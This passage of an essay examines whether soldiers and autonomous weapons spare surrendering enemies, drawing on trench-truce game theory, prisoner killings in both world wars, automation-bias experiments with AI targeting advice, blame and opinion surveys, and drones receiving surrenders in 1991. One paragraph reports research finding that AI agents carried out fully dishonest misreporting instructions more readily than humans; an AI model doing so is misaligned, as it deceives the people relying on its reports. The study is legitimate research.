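A unit gains more in that round by shooting, whatever the enemy does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the enemy holds fire, and 1 instead of 0 if the enemy shoots. If the two units meet only once, both therefore shoot and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had held fire.

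In the trenches the same units faced each other for long periods. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *w* of another, and that once a unit is attacked, it shoots in every later round. A unit that always holds its fire then has an expected total of 3/(1 − *w*) points. One that attacks gets 5 points at once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Holding fire scores higher whenever *w* is above one half. If *w* is 0.9, holding fire scores 30 points and attacking scores 14. If *w* is 0.2, the scores are 3.75 and 5.25.

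Soldiers can cooperate in this game without feeling pity. They held their fire largely because they wanted the enemy to do the same, so Ashworth's truces are much better evidence of prudence than of mercy. The truces were also fragile, and Axelrod thought that raids did the most to destroy them, because a general could check whether a raid had happened by asking for prisoners or counting his own casualties.

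### Riflemen who did not fire

The claim that most soldiers are reluctant to kill goes back largely to S. L. A. Marshall, an American army historian. In *Men Against Fire* (1947) he wrote that only about 15% of the men in an average infantry company fired their weapons during an engagement, and at best about a quarter did. He said he had learned this from group interviews with about 400 companies. Part of his explanation was that a normal man has an inner resistance to killing and will avoid it if he can.

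Historians doubt that Marshall had the data. In 1988, Roger Spiller found no sign in the surviving notebooks that Marshall had ever calculated such a ratio. John Westover, an assistant who accompanied Marshall to many interviews, could not remember him asking the men which of them had fired. Robert Engen later read questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers filled in during the same war, and found little sign that their men were failing to shoot.

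Even if Marshall's figure for how many soldiers fired were accurate, it would not measure mercy, since a man may hold his fire because he is terrified, sees nobody to shoot at or doesn't want to give away his position. Marshall saw the failure to fire as a fault that armies should correct, and he later reported that more than half of American riflemen fired in Korea. If he was right, better training overcame much of their reluctance within a few years.

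### Killing men who had given up

According to Morrow's *The Institutional Features of the Prisoners of War Treaties* (2001), a soldier who surrenders is in most danger between raising his hands and reaching a holding area behind enemy lines. At Courcelette, on the Somme, in September 1916, a Canadian soldier named Frank Maheux watched a friend die beside him. The Germans in front of him put up their hands, but Maheux wrote to his wife that he "saw red" and that they had surrendered too late.

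The Canadian historian Tim Cook, quoted in Legion Magazine, found reports of such killings from almost every Canadian unit and every rank, and thinks soldiers in probably all armies regularly did the same. Paul Hodges studied British soldiers' letters, diaries and memoirs for a 2006 thesis. He found that about one in four of those by men with long service on the western front contained an eyewitness report of such a killing.

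A single killing may have had many witnesses, so this does not mean that one soldier in four killed prisoners. Only a fraction of British troops took part in such killings, according to Brian Feltman's *Tolerance as a crime?* (2010), and the British captured around half a million Germans. But nobody counted the men killed while trying to surrender, so the share of attempts that failed is unknown.

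Revenge was the most common motive soldiers gave for killing prisoners, sometimes for a friend and sometimes for something as remote as the sinking of the liner *Lusitania*. Others did not want the burden of prisoners. A soldier in a neighbouring unit said that at Hooge in June 1915 an officer of the Royal Scots told his men to share their rations with some 300 prisoners, but the men shot all the prisoners instead.

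Some soldiers feared a trick, because Germans had waved white flags and then opened fire. Just before the Somme offensive, British headquarters told all ranks that an enemy who seemed to be surrendering had to prove his intention "beyond the possibility of misunderstanding". This increased the risk to men who were really surrendering, as a strict setting on a surrender recogniser would.

Officers did not always hold their men back. General Charles Broad, who had served on the staff, recalled that a brigadier tried to stop troops throwing bombs into dugouts whose occupants wanted to surrender. Hubert Gough, commander of the Fifth Army, reprimanded the brigadier for being too merciful.

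The Second World War was worse in some theatres. On the eastern front, Morrow writes, state policy reinforced the soldiers' own tendency to give no quarter. In the Pacific, brutality became widespread among American troops even though American policy did not encourage it. In Europe, German soldiers often killed American prisoners who were carrying German items because they assumed the prisoners had taken them from dead Germans.

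### Reserve Police Battalion 101

*Ordinary Men* (1992), by the American historian Christopher Browning, describes a massacre that combat cannot explain. Reserve Police Battalion 101 consisted mostly of middle-aged men from Hamburg. In July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, assembled them outside the Polish town of Józefów and told them they had to shoot its Jewish women, children and old people. Visibly upset, he added that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out. About a dozen of nearly 500 did so. The rest took part and killed about 1,500 people that day.

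More men asked for other duties or slipped away after the shooting began. Browning estimated that between 10% and 20% of those assigned to the firing squads eventually avoided shooting, and he found no case of a man being severely punished for refusing. His main sources were statements that members of the battalion gave to West German investigators in the 1960s, when they had good reason to exaggerate their reluctance.

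The victims were unarmed civilians, as at My Lai in 1968, so the case does not show how soldiers treat an enemy who surrenders. It is a harder test of the assumption that compassion restrains people, because the policemen saw their victims at close range, were in no danger from them, and could refuse. In explaining the killings, Browning stressed the pressure on the men to conform and to avoid leaving an unpleasant task to comrades. Daniel Goldhagen, who used many of the same statements, blamed hatred of Jews.

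A dozen policemen at Józefów refused to shoot, which a machine would not have done. Others did the shooting in their place, so the refusals kept the dozen from becoming killers but did not save the victims. Leveringhaus values a soldier's freedom to hold his fire, but that freedom helps the victim only if nobody else is ready to shoot.

### The surveys in Iraq

In 2006 the US Army's mental-health survey of soldiers in Iraq, MHAT IV, included questions about ethics. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports the answers of 1,320 soldiers. Thirteen per cent said they had damaged or destroyed private property when it wasn't necessary, and 6% said they had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily. Only 36% said they would report a member of their unit for mistreating a non-combatant, and 44% for injuring or killing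 an innocent non-combatant. A survey of 2,195 soldiers in 2007 produced similar figures.

Arkin uses MHAT IV to argue that machines might be able to behave better than human soldiers. The survey supports him more on whether soldiers report abuses than on whether they commit them. If fewer than half of soldiers would report a comrade who killed an innocent person, a human witness is a weak safeguard, and a machine that recorded everything might be a better one. But most of the soldiers did not admit to any violence against civilians, though some probably lied, and none of these questions covered killing people who were surrendering.

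Soldiers' conduct also seems to respond to training. Soldiers in one brigade spent 60 to 90 minutes discussing clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* with their own leaders. Before the session, 13.6% of those surveyed reported unnecessary damage to property, and about three months afterwards 5.0% of a new sample did. The share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

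Warner and colleagues had no untrained comparison group, and soldiers who had just heard the right answers may have been repeating them. Still, if even part of the improvement was real, machines should be compared with soldiers who have good training and good leaders. Frequent and intense combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct, and post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict it once the researchers accounted for combat. This fits Arkin's view that fighting itself makes people behave worse, but it doesn't show that machines would behave better.

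### Why captors accept surrender

Millions of soldiers have survived surrender, even though captors have many reasons to shoot. One old reason for sparing them is money. Medieval knights had a duty to accept the surrender of other Christian knights and, as Buchan notes, could ransom their captives. Common soldiers, for whom nobody would pay much, had no such protection.

In a 2004 article, the British historian Niall Ferguson considered the modern reasons for taking prisoners. As Dollery and Parsons summarise it, prisoners can provide information, work and serve as hostages, and their survival can encourage their comrades to surrender. States can also exchange prisoners for their own people, and some armies still reward soldiers for bringing them in. But a man with his hands up may be bluffing, and someone has to leave the fighting to escort him to the rear. Ferguson called the choice between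 shooting him and taking him prisoner the "Captor's Dilemma". Shooting him protects the captor now, but it may make the enemy fight harder against the captor's side later.

As an invented example, suppose an army surrounds 100 enemy soldiers. If they expect to survive captivity, 80 surrender and 20 fight on. If they expect their captors to shoot them, all 100 fight. Suppose also that one surrender in every 100 is a trick that kills a captor, and that every ten men who fight on kill one attacker. The army can then expect to lose 2.8 soldiers in the first case (0.8 to tricks and 2 in the fighting) and 10 in the second.

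The army is therefore 7.2 soldiers better off if its enemies trust it. But a captor who shoots the man in front of him avoids a 1% risk of death, and most of the harm falls on other soldiers who meet the next group. Economists call this an agency problem, because the person acting has different interests from the organisation he acts for. Armies try to solve it with discipline, and by making prisoners valuable to the men who take them.

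Dollery and Parsons object to the name "Captor's Dilemma" because it suggests the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game that Axelrod applied to the trenches. In that game both sides choose between the same two actions, whereas in a surrender one man decides whether to give himself up and the other whether to accept. The two men may also change places the following week. Dollery and Parsons still accept Ferguson's broader point that soldiers who each act in their own interest may kill more prisoners than is good for either side.

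### When soldiers give up

Ferguson's argument depends on soldiers surrendering more readily when they expect good treatment. The end of the First World War seems to support him. About 340,000 Germans surrendered between 18 July 1918 and the Armistice, greatly weakening their army, according to 1914-1918-online's *Prisoners of war*. Ferguson pointed out in *You don't win wars just by killing people* that if the side that killed more of the enemy won total wars, Germany should have won.

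He thinks the Second World War lasted longer partly because German and Japanese soldiers found it harder to surrender safely. Dollery and Parsons think this explanation fully fits only the eastern front. Germans surrendered to the western Allies in very large numbers in Tunisia and after the landings in France, even though their own side threatened to punish them severely. Japanese soldiers seldom gave up until the emperor's broadcast in August 1945, although the Americans had tried hard to persuade them.

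Good treatment by captors is therefore only one influence on whether soldiers surrender. Ferguson also lists the danger of fighting on, the chance that a soldier's own side will execute him for surrendering, the likely conditions in a prison camp, and the effects of discipline and training. Even if a robot spared everyone, a soldier who wanted to give up could still face execution by his own side.

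Governments do not always want enemies to surrender safely. Morrow notes that a state may deliberately mistreat prisoners so that its own soldiers, expecting retaliation, fight harder to avoid capture. One German soldier who watched the SS massacre nearly 300 Russian prisoners said he and his comrades already realized that Germans in Russian hands would suffer the same.

### Reciprocity between armies

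James Morrow, an American political scientist, has done the most systematic work on whether such expectations restrain armies. New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War* describes his data, which cover only wars between states, from 1899 to 1991. For each pair of opponents, such as Japan and the United States in the Second World War, he rated how well each side complied with the laws of war on nine issues, including prisoners and civilians. He rated whole states, so his data cannot show how often individual soldiers spared anyone.

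Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, reports that reciprocity is stronger when both sides have ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that ratify are more likely to comply, while ratification makes no difference to how non-democracies behave. Chilton, in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, used a survey experiment to test one possible reason and found qualified support for the idea that democracies may comply when they expect the enemy to do the same.

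Morrow writes in *Order within Anarchy* that compliance also depends on how much room a rule leaves for individuals to break it. Morrow (2009) observes in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* that states have mostly kept chemical weapons treaties, but their treatment of prisoners has varied much more. Part of the reason may be that a government controls its chemical weapons closely, whereas any private with a rifle can kill a prisoner.

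Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, argues that a government obeys a rule mainly when it would lose more from the enemy's retaliation than it could gain by breaking the rule first. The threat of retaliation can work without anyone carrying it out, but when it fails, prisoners suffer for things other people did. *The German spring reprisals of 1917* recounts how the German army made British and French prisoners work under shellfire on starvation rations, in retaliation for the Allies' use of German prisoners as labourers, some of them on the battlefield at Verdun.

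Reciprocity can also fail because neither side sees clearly what the other is doing. A government may hear that prisoners have died without knowing whether the enemy ordered their deaths, a guard killed them on his own, or one of its own submarines sank the ship carrying them, as happened to American prisoners of the Japanese. If it answered every report with a reprisal, a few mistakes could start a feud. Morrow therefore thinks armies do better to ignore small violations, respond to large ones, and leave each side to punish its own offenders.

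The threat of retaliation loses most of its deterrent effect when the fighting is about to end. In Japan, a group of officers at Fukuoka listened to the emperor's broadcast on 15 August 1945 and then beheaded 17 captured American airmen. One of the officers, Colonel Yoshinao Sato, later testified that the law under which they acted was meant to prevent further air raids by frightening American mothers, but by then the raids were almost over. In the terms of the trench game, *w* had fallen almost to zero. An American military commission still convicted Sato and 24 other officers three years later.

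### If the captor is a machine

If soldiers saw an autonomous weapon shoot men with raised hands, they would still warn others. The warning would be more useful than one about a human enemy, because the next human captor might be kinder, but there is little reason to expect that of another robot with the same software. If a type of robot reliably spared people, its reputation could spread just as quickly and encourage others to surrender.

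An army that owns robots would have less reason to care whether the enemy trusts them. In the invented example, an army that the enemy didn't trust lost 7.2 more soldiers for every 100 men it surrounded. With robots it would lose 7.2 more machines instead, and a general might accept that loss. He would still want prisoners for intelligence and exchange, but the robots could not bring them in.

A robot has none of the motives in the soldiers' letters, so the agency problem almost vanishes and the robot treats prisoners as the army programs it to. This is an advantage if the army wants to spare them. If it doesn't, it no longer has to rely on soldiers who may be unwilling. In August 1914 the German brigade commander Karl Stenger ordered his men to kill captured and wounded French soldiers. One of his men later recalled that most were stunned, though others were delighted. The order led to the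 deaths of at least twenty wounded men, but robots would have killed every captured or wounded French soldier they found.

Robots weaken reciprocity more than any other reason for sparing an enemy. Mistreating a captured robot would threaten no one, so an enemy can retaliate only against human prisoners, and he will capture few people from an army that sends machines forward and keeps its soldiers well back. Posner's condition would then often fail, because breaking the rule would bring little retaliation. If only one side had such machines, enemy soldiers would have to depend on that side's respect for the law, its wish for prisoners, or pressure from its public and allies. An army that still had many infantrymen within the enemy's reach would have more reason to make its robots spare people.

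Mistakes would also be harder to forgive. When a soldier murders a prisoner, his government can call it one man's crime and put him on trial. A software fault could make dozens of robots shoot surrendering men on the same day, and the enemy might reasonably take this for a policy. Axelrod recounts that a shell once burst near some British soldiers during a quiet spell in the trenches, and a German climbed up to shout an apology and blame the Prussian artillery. The robots' owner could apologise too, and withdraw them until engineers had fixed the fault. But to be believed, it might have to explain what triggered the fault, and the enemy could use that information against the next version.

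The truces Ashworth described would probably not survive if robots replaced the soldiers. They depended on men in both trenches who wanted to live through the day, and a robot has no such wish. It would keep firing through mealtimes unless someone ordered it to stop. The generals would have welcomed this, since they sent out raiding parties to break up the truces.

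## Experiments on people who kill or judge with machines

The letters and surveys that record how soldiers treated their enemies mostly date from before any machine could advise a soldier. Since then, researchers have run experiments in which people pick simulated targets with an AI's help, hurt a stranger on orders, or decide whom to blame for an air strike. Unlike a historian, an experimenter can give some people a machine's advice and others a human's while keeping everything else the same, but nobody in these experiments is in danger.

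### Checking the machine

Armies often answer their critics by promising to keep a person in the loop. This does little good if that person has automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a simulated drone mission to test whether people trust AI too much when deciding whether to kill. The experimenters reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, the participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

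The robot introduced itself as fallible, and its advice was random. It disagreed with participants in half of the trials, regardless of who was right, and they never learned during the task whether an answer was correct.

| | In the laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
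| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot disagreed, the online group did worse than a coin toss would have. Because the robot disagreed at random, it was right then only as often as the person had been wrong, about 35% of the time. The robot's appearance made little difference. People gave way to a talking humanoid in 67.9% of disagreements and to a plain machine that displayed its answer as text in 65.1%.

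The main weakness is the task, a memory test that, as Holbrook and colleagues say, does not resemble how armies identify targets. Participants had just watched eight images flash past, so they had good reason to doubt themselves.

It is also sensible to give way to an adviser who is better at the job. Suppose a person is right with probability *p* and a machine with probability *a*, there are only two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the person is right is

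*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *p*)].

This is above one half only if *p* is greater than *a*. Someone who is right 72% of the time should therefore stick to his answer against a robot that answers at random. If the machine is right 90% of the time, he would be right in only 22% of their disagreements and should usually give way. Holbrook's online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Switching made sense given that belief, but they had no good grounds for the belief.

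The formula also implies that if a person in the loop has only the same information as a more accurate machine, most of his objections will be mistakes. He becomes useful when he knows something the machine does not, for example that the opposing unit has been trying to surrender.

Some people trust AI for crude reasons. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), half of the participants tried to pick out a terrorist from scanning results, and none of them chose person C. The other half were also told that an AI had identified C, and 35% of them chose C. One explained that "advanced artificial intelligence cannot be wrong". The experiment tested only a single judgement, so it cannot show whether people would still trust the AI after its first obvious mistake.

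Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

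How often people changed their answers on an AI's advice depended on their knowledge of AI and experience with it. Those with the least background switched about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more teaches them its limits. But few people were near the top of the scale (only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly), so the 16% is mostly an estimate from a fitted curve.

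Switching is also a poor measure of automation bias, since a person who switches may be correcting a mistake. Even without a time limit, participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, hardly better than guessing, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. They reported that in the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%.

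Those percentages understate the problem, because they appear to include the trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also analysed wrong advice alone, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. They estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time, still about half the civilians' rate of 18.2%.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain this, but say they can't prove it. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right and the civilians 52%, so the cadets had more reason to trust their own judgment. The civilians also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had given many people experience of AI's mistakes. The cadets switched almost twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, which suggests that they were using the advice sensibly. The description made hardly any difference to the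 civilians.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups often rejected correct advice, the cadets in 44.4% of trials and the civilians in 45.1%. They call this algorithm aversion, and it would be a serious problem if true, because ignoring a good machine can also kill people. But the figures are hard to accept. Kahn and colleagues say they looked at advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, yet they seem to have included trials in which the AI and the participant already agreed. With 702 civilians, five easy trials each and an AI adviser in four of the nine versions, there should be about 1,560 easy trials with AI advice of any kind, and the paper counts 1,592. The advice was right in about half of the trials, so the 718 "rejections" would be about 90% of all the correct advice the civilians received. Many of those civilians had probably already given the right answer and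 kept it.

Trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little have both contributed to deaths in real operations. Horowitz and Kahn write that Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, partly because an automated system misidentified aircraft and crews routinely relied on its settings. Kahn and colleagues give the *Vincennes* as the opposite case, writing that its Aegis system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

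### Advice about right and wrong

The experiments described so far tested advice about facts, but *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied moral advice. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked on command exercises with either a robot assistant or a human one. They then faced an imaginary war in which they could choose how many soldiers and civilians would die. Saving every civilian would mean sacrificing all six million soldiers, and saving every soldier would mean sacrificing all four million civilians.

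The assistant first recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 with a human assistant. The assistant then recommended minimizing civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again. About half of the 30 ended with their original answers.

Some cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, yet those advised by the robot followed it about as often as the others followed the human. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference. Every cadet also heard the two recommendations in the same order. The second may have been more persuasive because it came last, or because most cadets already wanted to protect civilians. The study had no group without advice, so it cannot rule out that some cadets changed their minds simply because they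 were asked again.

If the choice had involved attacking those civilians, the first recommendation would have been to commit a war crime. A commander could not count on officers to reject such advice just because it came from a machine. But the cadets gave up the idea almost as easily as they had adopted it. An assistant that presented both considerations together might also have had less influence.

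### Short tests and long shifts

In all the experiments in which people changed an earlier answer, they had given that answer before hearing the advice. Researchers often recommend this order to protect against automation bias, because it makes people think for themselves first, but Holbrook's participants still deferred to the advice. A decision-support system such as Maven usually presents its proposal first, which may make people defer even more. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

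The experiments were also short. The West Point survey took most cadets about 12 minutes, while an officer may approve targets for an entire shift, and reports from Gaza describe very hurried approvals. Mitchell and colleagues review research on civilian systems and argue that overseeing a machine gradually makes people worse at the job. Users who must approve many requests in a row stop reading them closely, and people who rarely do a task themselves lose the skill they would need to notice an error. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from office work and programming, but it gives reason to expect that a cadet who rejected bad advice in a short test might accept it after six hours of approving targets.

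A person on the loop has to notice an error without being asked. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure failures to act when the machine gives no warning. Those are the failures that matter most when a supervisor watches a robot that has misclassified a surrendering soldier as an attacker.

### Killing at a distance

An operator who is far from his target may also find it easier to kill. Abraham Rutchick, an American psychologist, and his colleagues tested this in *Technologically Facilitated Remoteness Increases Killing Behavior* (2017) by giving people a machine that supposedly killed ladybirds. Participants who operated it over a video link killed more ladybirds than those in the same room as the machine.

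Insects are a poor substitute for people, and many of us kill them at close range without hesitation. The experiment is also more relevant to remotely operated weapons than to autonomous ones, because participants in both groups still decided on each killing. The pilot of a first-person-view drone is physically distant but sees his victim's face more clearly than many riflemen do. Physical distance and how well one can see the victim may have different effects, and the experiment changed both at once by comparing a room with a video link.

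Other researchers have studied the sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of an action and its effects. They ask participants to press a key that produces a sound a moment later, and to estimate the delay. People usually judge the delay to be shorter when they chose to press the key than when something else moved their finger, so psychologists treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

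The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues used this method in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016). Volunteers could earn a small sum by harming another person, in some cases with a painful electric shock. They judged the delay to be longer when the experimenter ordered them to press a particular key than when they chose for themselves. This suggests that people who say they were only following orders may be describing a real feeling, though it doesn't excuse them.

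Caspar's group later tested members of the armed forces in *The Effect of Military Training on the Sense of Agency and Outcome Processing* (2020). Working in a strict hierarchy seemed to go with a weaker sense of agency, even when participants chose freely, but trained officers showed a stronger one. The study compared different people at one point in time, so the officers may have differed from the others before their training. It also measured agency by asking participants to estimate a delay, which is very different from feeling responsible for a death.

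Aurora Salatino and colleagues added AI to this kind of experiment in *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral Decisions, Agency, and Responsibility* (2025). Cadets played drone operators who had to weigh an attack on enemies against the risk to others nearby. They worked alone, with an AI that favoured attacking, or with a more cautious one. The AI's recommendations influenced their decisions in the difficult cases. The cadets also said they felt less responsible when either AI was helping. But their estimates of the delay pointed to a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult cases, so the two measures are not consistent.

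If an adviser reduces a person's feeling of responsibility, handing over the task might reduce it further. Nils Köbis and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), where participants could earn more money by having a machine misreport a result. Participants asked for more cheating when they could set the machine a general goal, such as making a profit, than when they had to tell it exactly what to report. Machines were also much more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

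The finding is about cheating for small sums, not killing, but it fits the fear that someone could order an atrocity without spelling it out. A commander might set a robot to clear a trench as fast as possible and never say what should happen to men who surrender. An army could counter this by requiring the commander to choose an explicit rule about surrender before the robot will start.

### Whom people blame

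Sparrow feared that nobody could fairly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon does. Experiments can show whether people stop blaming anyone, though not whether their judgments are fair. For *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), the American political scientist James Igoe Walsh ran a survey that described military operations using different kinds of weapon. When the weapon was autonomous, people still held political and military leaders responsible for bad outcomes, and they also assigned responsibility to the designers and programmers.

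The public therefore seems to extend blame to more people rather than give it up. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that governments will escape criticism by blaming the machine, but it would not help a prosecutor prove what a programmer knew. Walsh's respondents were also told what had happened, whereas the public may never learn whether a weapon was acting autonomously.

In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people to judge an AI, an autonomous drone or a human pilot deciding whether to launch a missile strike on a terrorist compound. The strike would endanger a child, but cancelling it could allow a terrorist attack. Among those willing to judge the machines by moral standards, more than 80% thought the decision-maker should launch, whether human or machine. They assigned blame differently to the human, though, blaming a pilot who cancelled the strike more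 than one who launched it. Malle and colleagues think people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that could justify the launch, and were less inclined to see the machines that way.

People blamed the pilot more for holding back, although doing so protected a child. This suggests that people may blame a human for showing mercy. But the story made the launch look like the pilot's duty, and people might judge a pilot very differently for sparing a man with his hands up. According to Tossell and colleagues, other studies have found that people blame humans more for harmful actions and robots more for harmful failures to act, though the difference shrinks when the robot looks human.

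Many participants refused to make moral judgements about the machines. Only 72% were comfortable judging the AI, and only 51% the drone. The results on blame therefore come from people who already found it natural to think that a machine can do wrong.

### What the public accepts

Public opinion may matter legally as well as politically, because the Martens Clause also refers to the "dictates of public conscience". In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from studying satellite pictures to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

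That last use received the least support in every country, but its average score fell below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. (The scale runs from 1 to 7, so its midpoint is 4, although the paper gives it as 3.5 in one place.) In every country, people gave the non-lethal uses higher scores than the lethal ones.

People who believed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were less willing to accept the autonomous system, but this belief had almost no connection with their overall view of the six uses. The belief that AI benefits society predicted support much better. Even for the autonomous system, its link with support was about four times as strong. Jungherr and colleagues infer that everyday experience with AI may shape opinion about military AI more than arguments about killer robots do.

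The survey's wording probably made the autonomous system more acceptable, because it described the system as defensive and "enemy units" could mean tanks or people. Someone who approved of it might still object to a robot that targets individual soldiers. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, whose citizens have more reason than most to have thought about the question.

An earlier American study, Michael Horowitz's *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), found that support for autonomous weapons depends on context. Respondents were more willing to develop them if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. Polls that ask about killer robots in the abstract are therefore a poor guide to what the public would tolerate in a war. Asking people to imagine a soldier shot while surrendering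 would probably reduce support.

### Testing the machine itself

How well people check a weapon matters less if the weapon rarely makes mistakes. Good evidence of a low error rate requires a test on people who are surrendering, and neither Heller nor Wood cited one.

A useful test would report wrongful attacks and needless restraint separately. It would also need many trials. A machine that misses 1% of surrenders has about a 5% chance of passing 299 independent trials without an error (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05), so a tester would need about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. After 30 successes in a row, the tester could say only that the rate is probably below 10%.

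The trials would have to be independent, because 300 frames from one video of the same man would count as little more than one trial. The result would hold only for the conditions in the test, so 300 successes on a clear summer day would not show how the machine responds to men in winter smocks. An army would need enough trials for each important combination of clothing, light, distance and posture. Testing whether the machine recognizes wounded people would be harder than testing it on raised hands, because an unconscious man makes no gesture and actors can imitate only some injuries.

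Language models would need a separate test. A model might correctly explain that an enemy who surrenders is protected, or judge a written case that says a soldier dropped his rifle. On a battlefield, a person or a sensor would first have to establish that he dropped it. A good score on written cases would show that a model can state the rule and apply it to given facts, but not that a weapon using the model could apply it on a battlefield.

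### A laboratory without an enemy

Participants in Holbrook's simulation were less willing to reverse a judgement that a target was civilian than a judgement that it was an enemy, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a game. They risked nothing by holding their fire, but a soldier who hesitates may die, so that reluctance could disappear in combat. On the other hand, a participant who fires readily when nobody will die might find it much harder if he could see a real person through the camera.

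Fear could make people rely on a machine's advice more or less. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that stress makes people trust machines more, because they have less attention to spare and want help from a teammate. The crew of the *Vincennes* were under extreme stress and, on Kahn's account, did the opposite. Without experiments that create similar stress, the reversal rates in Holbrook's table and the cadets' much lower rates are weak grounds for predicting what people would do in a war.

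The results should transfer best to people whose work resembles the experiments. An analyst who approves targets in an office is physically safe, sees the enemy on a screen and may never learn whether he was right. His training differs from that of Holbrook's participants and his decisions can kill real people, but an infantryman in a trench differs from the participants in almost every way.

Participants in Holbrook's and Horowitz and Kahn's experiments had to judge whether a target was an enemy. A soldier who surrenders is still an enemy, so a person who identifies him correctly still has to decide to spare him. To study that decision, researchers could adapt the drone task by showing some enemies with their hands up while the AI still recommends an attack, then count how many participants refuse.

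## Surrender to drones and robots in Ukraine, and other field reports

Soldiers have been surrendering to unmanned machines since 1991, sometimes on camera. These cases are closer than any experiment to the situation of a soldier who climbs out of his trench in front of a robot. But nearly all the accounts come from the side that took the prisoners or from a company that sells robots, so it matters who was watching, who decided to spare the soldiers, who led them away and who reported it.

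### A battleship's drone in 1991

In the last days of the Gulf War, the American battleships *Missouri* and *Wisconsin* were shelling Iraqi positions near Kuwait City from beyond the horizon. Their crews saw what they were hitting through the cameras of the Pioneer, an unarmed, remotely piloted aircraft about four metres long. According to the U.S. Navy's *RQ-2A Pioneer Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)* (2020), the *Missouri* had just wrecked the defences of Faylaka Island when the *Wisconsin* sent its own Pioneer over. The crew flew it low so that the defenders would hear the engine and know they were targets. The Iraqis waved handkerchiefs, undershirts and bedsheets, and the drone's crew called the captain and asked, "Sir, they want to surrender, what should I do with them?"

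The *Wisconsin*'s drone could not collect the soldiers who surrendered to it. The chronology in HistoryCentral's *United States Naval Aviation 1910-1995* records that forty soldiers surrendered to the drone on 27 February, and that helicopters with loudspeakers rounded up surrendering troops on Faylaka on 3 March. If the forty were among those troops, they waited four days to be collected.

The details vary between accounts. Another U.S. Navy history credits the *Missouri*'s drone and describes hundreds of men waving white flags. James Coyne's *Air Power in the Gulf*, which PBS quotes, mentions five men. The earliest report, the Los Angeles Times' *Giving Up*, relies on an American officer who told journalists that armed Iraqis had tried to surrender to a drone. The accounts may combine several incidents, since the Navy says people on the ground tried to signal to all of its drone units at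 one time or another.

The drone was unarmed, and in the Navy's accounts the danger came from the battleships' guns. Gunners who cannot see their target cannot notice a surrender, so the drone's camera gave the Iraqis a chance that shelling usually does not offer. It also gave the captain a duty, since he could hardly claim afterwards that nobody had noticed the bedsheets. According to the chronology, the forty men thought the aircraft was manned. It was not, but a person could see them through its camera.

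### "I Want to Live"

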